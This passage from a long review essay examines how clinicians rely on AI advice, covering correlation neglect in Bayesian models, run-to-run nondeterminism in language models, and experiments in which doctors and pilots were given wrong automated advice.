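A weaker version of the trap remains even if nobody changes their behaviour. As an AI becomes more accurate, it is right in a larger share of its disagreements with the doctor, so a doctor who overrules it as readily as before will more often be wrong to do so. In the knee data, the AI was right in 284 of 507 disagreements. To do better than an AI like this, a person has to be good at telling its mistakes from its correct answers.

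The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues suggest slowing doctors down, for example by making them record a judgement before they see the advice, but all seven studies already did this. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), the original report on the knee and ECG experiments, suggests that this step may even have contributed to under-reliance, because committing to an answer makes doctors cling to it. Those experiments also included a condition in which doctors saw the advice first. ECG readers in that condition reached 82% to 83% accuracy, compared with 63% to 69% for those who answered first. The gap is surprisingly large, and the two conditions used different readers, so the result needs repeating. But the eight outcomes can't be filled in without that first answer, so the measurement may itself produce some of the under-reliance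 it records.

The knee result warrants caution for other reasons too. Cabitza and colleagues reported that radiologists who answered first and then saw plain advice reached 84% to 85% accuracy, higher than both the AI's accuracy and their own without advice. Those who also saw a map of the image regions behind the advice reached only 73% to 80%. The two conditions average about 81%, so pooling them does not explain the 77% in the later counts. The later counts also include more than the 1,440 decisions that 12 radiologists would make by reading 120 cases each.

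Five of the seven AI systems, including all four in the failures, were simulated, meaning that the researchers supplied advice with a chosen accuracy, such as 80% for the knee scans. A simulated AI may not make mistakes on the same cases as a real one. In the knee data, the errors of radiologist and AI have a correlation of only 0.04, compared with 0.36 in the colorectal data, which came from a real system.

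The person and the AI were both wrong at first in only 5% of knee cases, so someone who always took the right side in a disagreement would have been right in about 95%. The pair was right in 77%. In the colorectal data, that maximum was about 87%, and the pair reached 80%. Low error dependence gives a pair more room to improve, but how much it improves depends on the person.

Common measures of good reliance can also mislead. One requires people to accept right advice more often than they reject it, and to overrule wrong advice more often than they follow it. The doctors assessing ulcerative colitis failed this standard because they rejected right advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times, but they still achieved complementarity because they overruled wrong advice 494 times. All these comparisons also count every error equally, so a pair could become more accurate by raising fewer false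 alarms while missing more disease.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The eight outcomes describe what people did with advice but not why. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) starts from one possible reason, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even though it is partly based on facts they have already used.

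In one example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After a single flag, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence, two flags raise the chance to 83%. But if the AI reacts to the same shadow on the same X-ray as the doctor, and so always agrees with the doctor, its flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%.

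To calculate how much harm this does, Amin and colleagues consider someone estimating an unknown quantity. The person and the AI each average a number of noisy clues. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so more clues mean higher precision. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The loss is the average squared error of the final estimate. Writing τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH for the person's and τA for the AI's, the losses are:

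Person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τA)

Person with AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The last formula follows from how the person combines the evidence. Someone who believes the three sources are independent weights each by its precision and divides the sum by the total precision, T. Before the division, each source adds its precision squared times its variance to the error variance. That product equals its precision, so the three add up to T. Shared clues also correlate the person's error with the AI's, which adds 2 × τH × τA × their covariance. The covariance is λ/τH, so this extra term is 2λτA. Dividing T + 2λτA by T² gives the formula.

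Suppose the prior precision is 1, the person's is 4 and the AI's is 2. Working alone, the person has a loss of 1/5 = 0.20. With an overlap of 0.2, the assisted loss is 1/7 + 0.8/49 ≈ 0.16, so the advice helps. With an overlap of 0.8, the assisted loss rises to 1/7 + 3.2/49 ≈ 0.21, and the person would have done better without the AI.

The advice in the high-overlap case was honest and informative. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would have used it to reduce the loss from 0.200 to about 0.195. Counting the shared clues twice adds about 0.013 to the loss, which is more than the advice could have removed. In this model, double counting makes advice harmful when more than half of the AI's clues are redundant and its precision is below (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1). For an overlap of 0.8, that threshold is 3.

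The next table shows what happens as the AI improves.

| Loss | AI precision 2 | AI precision 4 | AI precision 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| AI alone | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Person with AI, overlap 0.2 | 0.159 | 0.131 | 0.120 |
| Person with AI, overlap 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

At an overlap of 0.8, the pair does best only while the AI's precision is between 3 and about 4.4. Above that, the AI does better alone. At an overlap of 0.2, the AI outperforms the pair only once its precision exceeds about 12.9, more than three times the person's. Amin and colleagues conclude that whenever there is some overlap, AI alone eventually outperforms the pair, unless people learn to use its advice better.

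"Eventually" depends on the AI continuing to find new clues, and some may be out of its reach, such as what a doctor notices at the bedside. Suppose the AI can obtain only three-quarters of the doctor's evidence, a precision of 3 out of 4. If the overlap stays at 0.8, the AI's own precision cannot exceed 3/0.8 = 3.75. That is below 4.4, so the pair stays ahead however well the AI uses the evidence it can obtain.

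The model also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, that each error matters in proportion to its square, and that overlap stays the same as the AI improves. More questionably, it assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are, ignore the overlap completely, and never learn from experience.

### How people weigh advice in practice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the main clinical evidence for correlation neglect. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and were scored against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy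 when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the model that best fit these responses combined two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading of the same image. Underweighting alone could make the advice less useful but could not make it harmful. Treating the two as independent can make it harmful, so the researchers think this mistake explains the cases that got worse.

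Another experiment casts doubt on whether people reason this way in general. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them revise. Those who already put the chance above about 62% hardly changed their estimates, on average, when the AI also chose "over 21", though agreement should have made them more confident if they took it as independent confirmation. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they held strongly. The kind of updating rule that Agarwal and colleagues used predicted these changes less well than two alternatives, even when Kovach and colleagues dropped the assumption that people neglect dependence. However, the recommendation gave only the more likely side, so people already on that side may have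 felt they had learned nothing. The radiologists saw a probability, which gives more opportunity for double counting.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds distrust to the same researchers' original model, analysing yes-or-no decisions by someone who may give the AI less weight than it deserves. The study estimated that weight from 315 online workers who answered test questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although they gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap entirely, but were not enough to determine how much of it they took into account, partly because the overlap was small (about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b).

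In this model, distrust can protect people who ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If they otherwise give a weak AI its full weight, it does harm once the overlap exceeds 0.5. If they give it only 0.285 of that weight, it does harm only when the overlap exceeds about 0.86. Persuading people to trust an AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if they keep counting shared evidence twice. It could also help if the AI is strong and brings mostly new information.

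Kong and colleagues tested this by simulating workers who chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given their own confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the simulated workers accepted its answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and the pair's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%. That was still below GPT-4o's accuracy alone, which was 88.4%. With Llama, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The real workers had an advantage there because they could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

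## Repeated-run measurements: how much machines and people vary on the same case

A language model that reads the same patient's record twice may give two different answers, and so may a doctor. Researchers measure this variation by repeating the case and changing nothing else. The decision models above leave out the AI's variation because they give it one answer to each case.

### Why the same question can get different answers

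A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. Before the conversion, the software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If the only serious candidates are "urgent", with a score of 2, and "routine", with a score of 1, the software picks "urgent" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5.

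The model predicts each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked. One different word early on can therefore change everything that follows. For example, a model that has just written "urgent" is likely to then give reasons for urgency. If the system can look up records or place orders, the different word may also lead to a different action.

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, the text often varies between runs because the scores shift slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

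The order changes because many people share the same hardware. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes requests from different users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the processor divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A doctor who asks the same question twice can therefore get different answers because other people are using the system, even though none of their text enters the calculation. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. Thinking Machines also multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got identical results each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel parts of the processor finish in an unpredictable order.

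The company also asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed. When the engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change raised the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

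Such tiny shifts change a model's choice only where two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Its top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two highest scores were closest. That is only about one step in 500, but a long answer has many steps. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Extra training to widen the gap between the top scores reduced this to 38.1% but slightly lowered accuracy.

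Sometimes the answer changes along with the wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. Calculating with more digits removed nearly all the variation.

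The company that runs a model may also change it. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says changes on the company's side can affect output, and offers developers a "fingerprint" that shows when the configuration is different. A doctor using a finished product probably never sees this fingerprint. Developers can also send a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable, but Microsoft's *reproducible output* says some variation is "not uncommon" even when both seed and fingerprint match. Anthropic's *Method*, a page of developer documentation, warns that a temperature of zero will not make results fully deterministic. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* measured this variation in five models that companies run for their customers. With settings meant to prevent variation, accuracy differed by up to 15% across ten runs.

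### Medical systems run again on the same patient

The most direct clinical measurement comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-120b the coded records of real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, England, and asked it to find medication problems and propose what to do about them. An experienced clinician reviewed its output for 277 patients. To measure repeatability, the researchers ran the system ten times per patient, and a scoring program rated each output from 0 to 1 for how well its problems and proposals matched the clinician's.

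Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) had highly consistent results, defined as a standard deviation below 0.1 across their ten scores. On average, a patient's best and worst scores were 0.55 apart, more than half the scale. The scoring program was also a language model, but its own scores had an average standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the system, so variation in its scoring explains little of the spread. The scores may understate how much the advice changed, because two outputs with different mistakes can get the same score.

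Runs were more consistent on the simpler question of whether a patient needed any intervention, at least when the answer was yes. When one run flagged a patient, other runs did too 96.4% of the time. When one run raised no flag, others agreed only 62.9% of the time, so a second run would have recommended intervention for more than a third of the patients the first had not flagged.

Normand and colleagues also used the repeated runs to look for anchoring, in which people move towards an answer they have already seen. The clinician saw the system's output before judging it, and agreed with its flags for 95.7% of patients. The researchers calculated that a system whose output varied this much between runs should have matched a fixed standard for only 87.8%, and attributed the difference to anchoring. The idea is good, but 87.8% is too low a ceiling. By the published rates, two runs would disagree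 about roughly 11% of patients. When two runs disagree on a yes-or-no flag, one of them must be right, so the system could still be right for almost 95% of patients on average, close to the clinician's 95.7% agreement.

Stronger models also vary on individual cases, though an overall score may not show it. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on two sets of clinical questions, with two ways of supplying the evidence. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, yet only 70.5% to 84.5% of questions got the same score in all five runs, because improvements on some questions offset declines on others.

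How a system uses its model affects how much its answers vary between runs. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares methods of judging how urgently patients need care, each run ten times on 50 scenarios. A version that followed a medical guideline step by step was right on every run for 47 scenarios, while one that searched the web changed its answer on 13. Adding steps can also increase variation. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, used models to remove identifying details from clinical notes. Over five trials, the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.002 with a single call to the model and 0.018 with a chain of calls.

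Variation has more serious consequences when the system acts. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models as agents in a simulated hospital record system. An "order" here is anything the agent tries to write to the record, such as a blood pressure reading, a prescription or a referral. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. The table counts tasks, not runs.

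| | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent placed an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing from some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

In one task, Llama had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run recorded "118/77" under the code for the upper (systolic) reading, another recorded 118 under the code for the lower (diastolic) reading, and a third recorded 77 under the diastolic code, which was the correct number for that code. In a task about magnesium, one run requested a gram of the drug while another only recorded an observation. The runs usually diverged at the agent's first step.

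The benchmark's pass-or-fail scoring hid much of this variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher temperature, all five runs failed, but with different orders. The agents were weak, passing between 18% and 31% of runs. Whenever an agent passed a task on all five runs, its orders differed at most in a label. The experiment therefore shows that agents fail in inconsistent ways, but it leaves open whether the orders of good agents also vary when they succeed.

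Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested the models at temperature zero. With one request at a time on a local machine, both models repeated their answers exactly. When other requests shared the batch, four of 12 test conditions produced more than one answer in 20 attempts. A hospital that tests a system on an otherwise idle machine may therefore see consistent answers that begin to vary once many clinicians use it.

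### Doctors vary too

Models varied less than doctors in one study. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 American primary-care physicians surveyed in 2017. Each physician rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening or advice on diet. The survey described two patients, each in a long and a short visit. Across these four situations, the median standard deviation of the ratings was 0.77 to 1.39 for physicians and 0.40 to 0.55 for models.

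These numbers measure different things. The physicians' spread comes from 137 people who each answered once. The researchers asked each model to play 137 invented physicians, varying their sex, age, experience, working hours and type of practice. The models' spread combines the effect of these descriptions with the randomness of sampling, so it doesn't show how much one model's answers would vary if it were asked the identical question 137 times.

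In short visits, 38% of physicians were likely to discuss diet, exercise or weight, compared with 8.8% of simulated physicians. The models were more uniform than the doctors on this point, but also worse, given that Avnat and colleagues regard such advice as valuable and already neglected.

A doctor who sees the same case again may also contradict their own earlier judgement. The survey cannot show how often, because nobody answered it twice. The spread among doctors combines two parts:

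variance of all ratings = variance between doctors + variance within each doctor

A standard deviation of 1.39 means a total variance of 1.93. If each doctor's repeated ratings of the same case had a standard deviation of 0.5, the stable differences between doctors would have a standard deviation of √(1.93 − 0.25) = 1.30. If repeated ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0, it would be 0.97. The split matters because a second doctor helps with the differences between doctors, while a second look by the same doctor could average out some of that doctor's own variation. To measure the split, researchers have to show doctors the same case again, after enough time or hidden among enough others that they don't recognise it. A model is much easier to retest because a fresh run retains nothing from the previous one.

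Experts can also be consistent in their mistakes. In the work on clinical notes, three trained annotators created the answer key by marking every identifying detail they could find. The models removed 414 items that were not in the key. Palacios and colleagues had an expert check 49 of these, and all 49 were identifying details the annotators had missed, such as hospital abbreviations and operating room codes. The same annotators would probably have missed them again. The four best models also shared 20.3% of their misses.

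### What repetition can remove

An error is random to the extent that it comes and goes when the same case is run again, and systematic to the extent that it recurs. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about one patient and errs on 30% of runs. If someone runs it five times and takes the majority answer, the majority is wrong when at least three runs are wrong:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

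Voting reduces the error rate from 30% to 16%. For a patient on whom the model errs 60% of the time, the same calculation gives an error rate of 68% with voting. Adding more runs lowers the first rate further and raises the second.

| One run wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 15 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repetition removes only the random part of the error and leaves the model's most common answer, right or wrong. For a one-word answer, a single run at temperature zero gives much the same result, since it always picks the most likely word. The calculation also requires independent runs, and five runs with the same seed may just repeat one draw.

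An ordinary accuracy test cannot separate the two kinds of error. A model that errs on 30% of runs for every patient and a model that is always wrong about 30% of patients and always right about the rest both score 70% when tested once on each patient. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduces the first model's error rate to 16% but leaves the second's at 30%. In Eckhardt and Lee's reliability theory, every patient is equally difficult for the first model, while difficulty varies as much as it can for the second.

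### What one clinician sees

A clinician normally sees only one run of a model and can't tell from the screen whether another run would have given the opposite advice. If the model errs on 30% of runs for a patient, two clinicians who each consult it once will get different advice 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. Their disagreement may then look like a difference of professional opinion, even though it came from variation between the model's runs.

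Removing randomness from a system makes it easier to test but not necessarily safer, because everyone who consults it then gets the same mistakes. Suppose two clinicians consult a model separately about each patient and follow its advice. If the model errs at random on 30% of runs, it misleads both of them 9% of the time. If it is always wrong about the same 30% of patients, it misleads both clinicians about all of those patients, and the second clinician provides no check.

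Rerunning the system can be dangerous because a clinician who is wrong about a patient could keep asking until it agrees. With a 30% error rate, three independent runs will produce at least one wrong answer 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

A better use of repetition is to run the model several times and warn the clinician when the answers differ. How many errors this would reveal depends on the model. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked several models four-option general-knowledge questions, repeating each question ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same answer at least nine times. The last column below, calculated from their rounded results, shows the share of wrongly answered questions on which the model was inconsistent.

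| Model and temperature | Questions with inconsistent answers | Errors that a warning would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, 0.3 | 21% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, 1.0 | 50% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 0.3 | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 1.0 | 6% | 20% |

At a temperature of 0.3, the larger Llama was consistent on 98% of questions and consistently wrong on 18%. A warning triggered by disagreement between runs would almost never appear and would miss about 19 errors in 20. For the smaller model at a temperature of 1.0, the same warning would catch most errors but interrupt the user on half of all questions. These are older models, and results may differ on medical questions, but in general, the more consistent a model is, the less useful disagreement is for finding its errors. A clinician who assumes that a model's consistent answers are correct will be misled by the errors it repeats.

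Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that a process needs stable consequences rather than identical text. They call two results "process-equivalent" if they match in every property that later steps use, and they propose a fixed check that each result must pass before it takes effect. Their example is software development, where two differently written programs can do the same job. Some of the variation in the hospital-record experiment was harmless in this sense. The smaller model gave three versions of an answer about a deteriorating patient, but all three recommended the same action. Two referrals spelled a procedure's name differently but carried the same code.

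The argument is persuasive, but someone has to decide in advance which properties matter. A check of only the benchmark's verdict would have treated the 22 tasks with changing orders as stable. Decision support adds another problem because a clinician reads the text, and a firmer tone or a different supporting reason could change whether they accept the same recommendation. Mandl and colleagues allow human approval as part of the check, but the same person might approve a result one week and reject it another.

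## Experiments that give people wrong advice

Running a case many times shows how much a system's answers vary, but not how a wrong answer affects the person who reads it. Ordinary use makes this hard to learn because systems tend to fail on difficult cases, where people also fail. When both are wrong, nobody can tell whether the person followed the system or would have made the same mistake alone. Experimenters can separate these two explanations by choosing which cases come with wrong advice. If they randomly assign some doctors to see a wrong diagnosis for a patient and others to see the right one, any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance comes from the advice, because both groups face the same case.

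If experimenters plant the errors at random, the index t from the reliability models measures the machine's influence instead of shared difficulty. But random planting also breaks the link between the machine's errors and the difficult cases, which a clinic needs to know about to predict how often the person and the machine will both be wrong on the same case. These experiments can therefore show how strongly wrong advice sways people, but not how often people will receive it or whether it will come when they are least able to spot it.

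### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students operated a basic flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the correct button. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

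Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted those instructions.

These students thought the aid was fallible, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently doubt a machine in general and still fail to check it on a particular occasion. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

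Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, also gives results for the events that the aid handled correctly. The table shows the average number of correct responses per student. The figure for wrong instructions without the aid follows from the published totals, since students without an aid received no wrong instructions.

| Type of event | Number of events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
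|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events in the 1999 article's experiment, students with the aid did better than those without it. They did worse on the 12 events on which the aid failed, and the abstract's statement that people without the aid outperformed those with it is true only of those events. Students with the aid gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and lost about 0.51 for each one it got wrong. If students had reacted the same way to a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which they would not be in a real cockpit.

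Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, though they later answered on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

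In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people anyway. When describing their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. Asking people why they followed a machine is therefore a poor substitute for recording what was on the screen.

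### Mammograms that the software misread

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, used errors that a real tool had made rather than invented ones. They had been analysing the British study of 50 readers and 180 cases, but the marking software had missed only about 16 cancers in that study, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. So they assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 with cancer. The software had missed 20 of these cancers, marking only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in nine. The researchers otherwise kept the set as similar as they could to the earlier ones, so that readers would not realise how much worse the software was performing.

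Twenty readers who saw the software's output recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers wondered whether the cancers were too hard to see, so they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software. This group recalled 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
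| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

The researchers did not plan the second group from the start, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random, and the table suggests that the groups may have differed. Readers without the software recalled more women in every category, including healthy women and women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. They may just have been more willing to recall women, which might explain a gap of about nine points, the size of the gap on correctly marked cancers. But the gap on unmarked cancers was 25 points, and still 21 after the researchers removed six cancers that experienced readers judged to be probably invisible. The software probably did mislead readers, though by less than the raw figures suggest.

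Ten of the readers who used the software filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Although the software had missed two-thirds of the cancers, five of the ten thought its marks had been more useful than in the original study, because fewer of them were distracting.

A later experiment used invented advice, which allowed a cleaner comparison. As *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes it, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

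| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the system's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but even they were wrong more often than right. A hospital that tested its staff only with a system that was working well would not discover how much it depended on its senior radiologists.

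### Physicians trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial by Qazi and colleagues later published in NEJM AI, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

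Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those given the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

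These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, since 62% and 90.5% average about 76%. On that assumption, physicians still reached the right diagnosis in most of these cases, but errors rose from about one case in ten to nearly four in ten. Some physicians may also have noticed an error and then distrusted sound advice in other cases, so part of the loss may have been under-reliance.

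In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. This is a fair objection to the term "automation bias", which implies that people defer to machines in particular. To show that they do, the trial would have needed another group who received the same wrong suggestions from a person, such as a senior colleague. The second readers in English breast screening showed that people do influence one another in this way.

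The objection matters less for safety. A hospital needs to know how many wrong diagnoses a tool's errors will cause, and that number doesn't depend on whether a textbook with the same errors would cause as many. The source of the advice matters more when choosing a remedy. Teaching people about machines may help if they trust machines too much, but if they are just responding to plausible but false information, they need better information or an independent way to check it.

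The lack of a group without AI is a bigger limitation for anyone deciding whether to adopt a tool. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy or merely failed to improve it. If they would also have been right in 62% of the three altered cases without any advice, the wrong advice made no difference to their accuracy. If they would have been right in 85%, it lowered their accuracy by 23 percentage points.

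Other experiments do have such a baseline. In the cockpit simulation, students with the aid did much worse when it failed than students who had no aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below its level without AI, while correct advice made a right decision far more likely. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than no advice, but Qazi and colleagues' results don't show how much of the 14-point difference was due to this harm and how much to the lost benefit of correct advice.

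### Learning that the advice is wrong

The physicians in that trial saw only six cases, so they had little chance to discover that the AI was unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave each doctor 60 cases. The patients, their disease and the drug were fictitious. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

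The group labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

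| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Right answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Following the labels made it harder to find out that they were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. Because doctors treated more of these patients, more of them recovered, about 65% compared with 48% of the "less sensitive" group. The AI's predictions would therefore have seemed correct to a doctor who looked only at how many patients recovered in each group. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare the treated patients in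 the two groups.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors in the second experiment still rated the useless drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" group, even though patients recovered equally often regardless of their label or what the doctor did.

The labels in the first experiment also did harm. Of every 30 patients labelled "less sensitive", about ten missed a drug they would have received with the other label, and about five of those ten failed to recover as a result.

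The doctors were not unreasonable to give the labels some weight. Vinas and colleagues did not tell them how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, and a doctor who assumed it had been properly validated had some reason to trust it over 60 patients of their own. The experiments also do not show that the labels influenced doctors because they came from an AI. An earlier version with members of the public gave similar results without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI. In the first experiment, the labels did not noticeably have more influence on doctors who rated the AI as more reliable, which also fits Zwaan and colleagues' objection.

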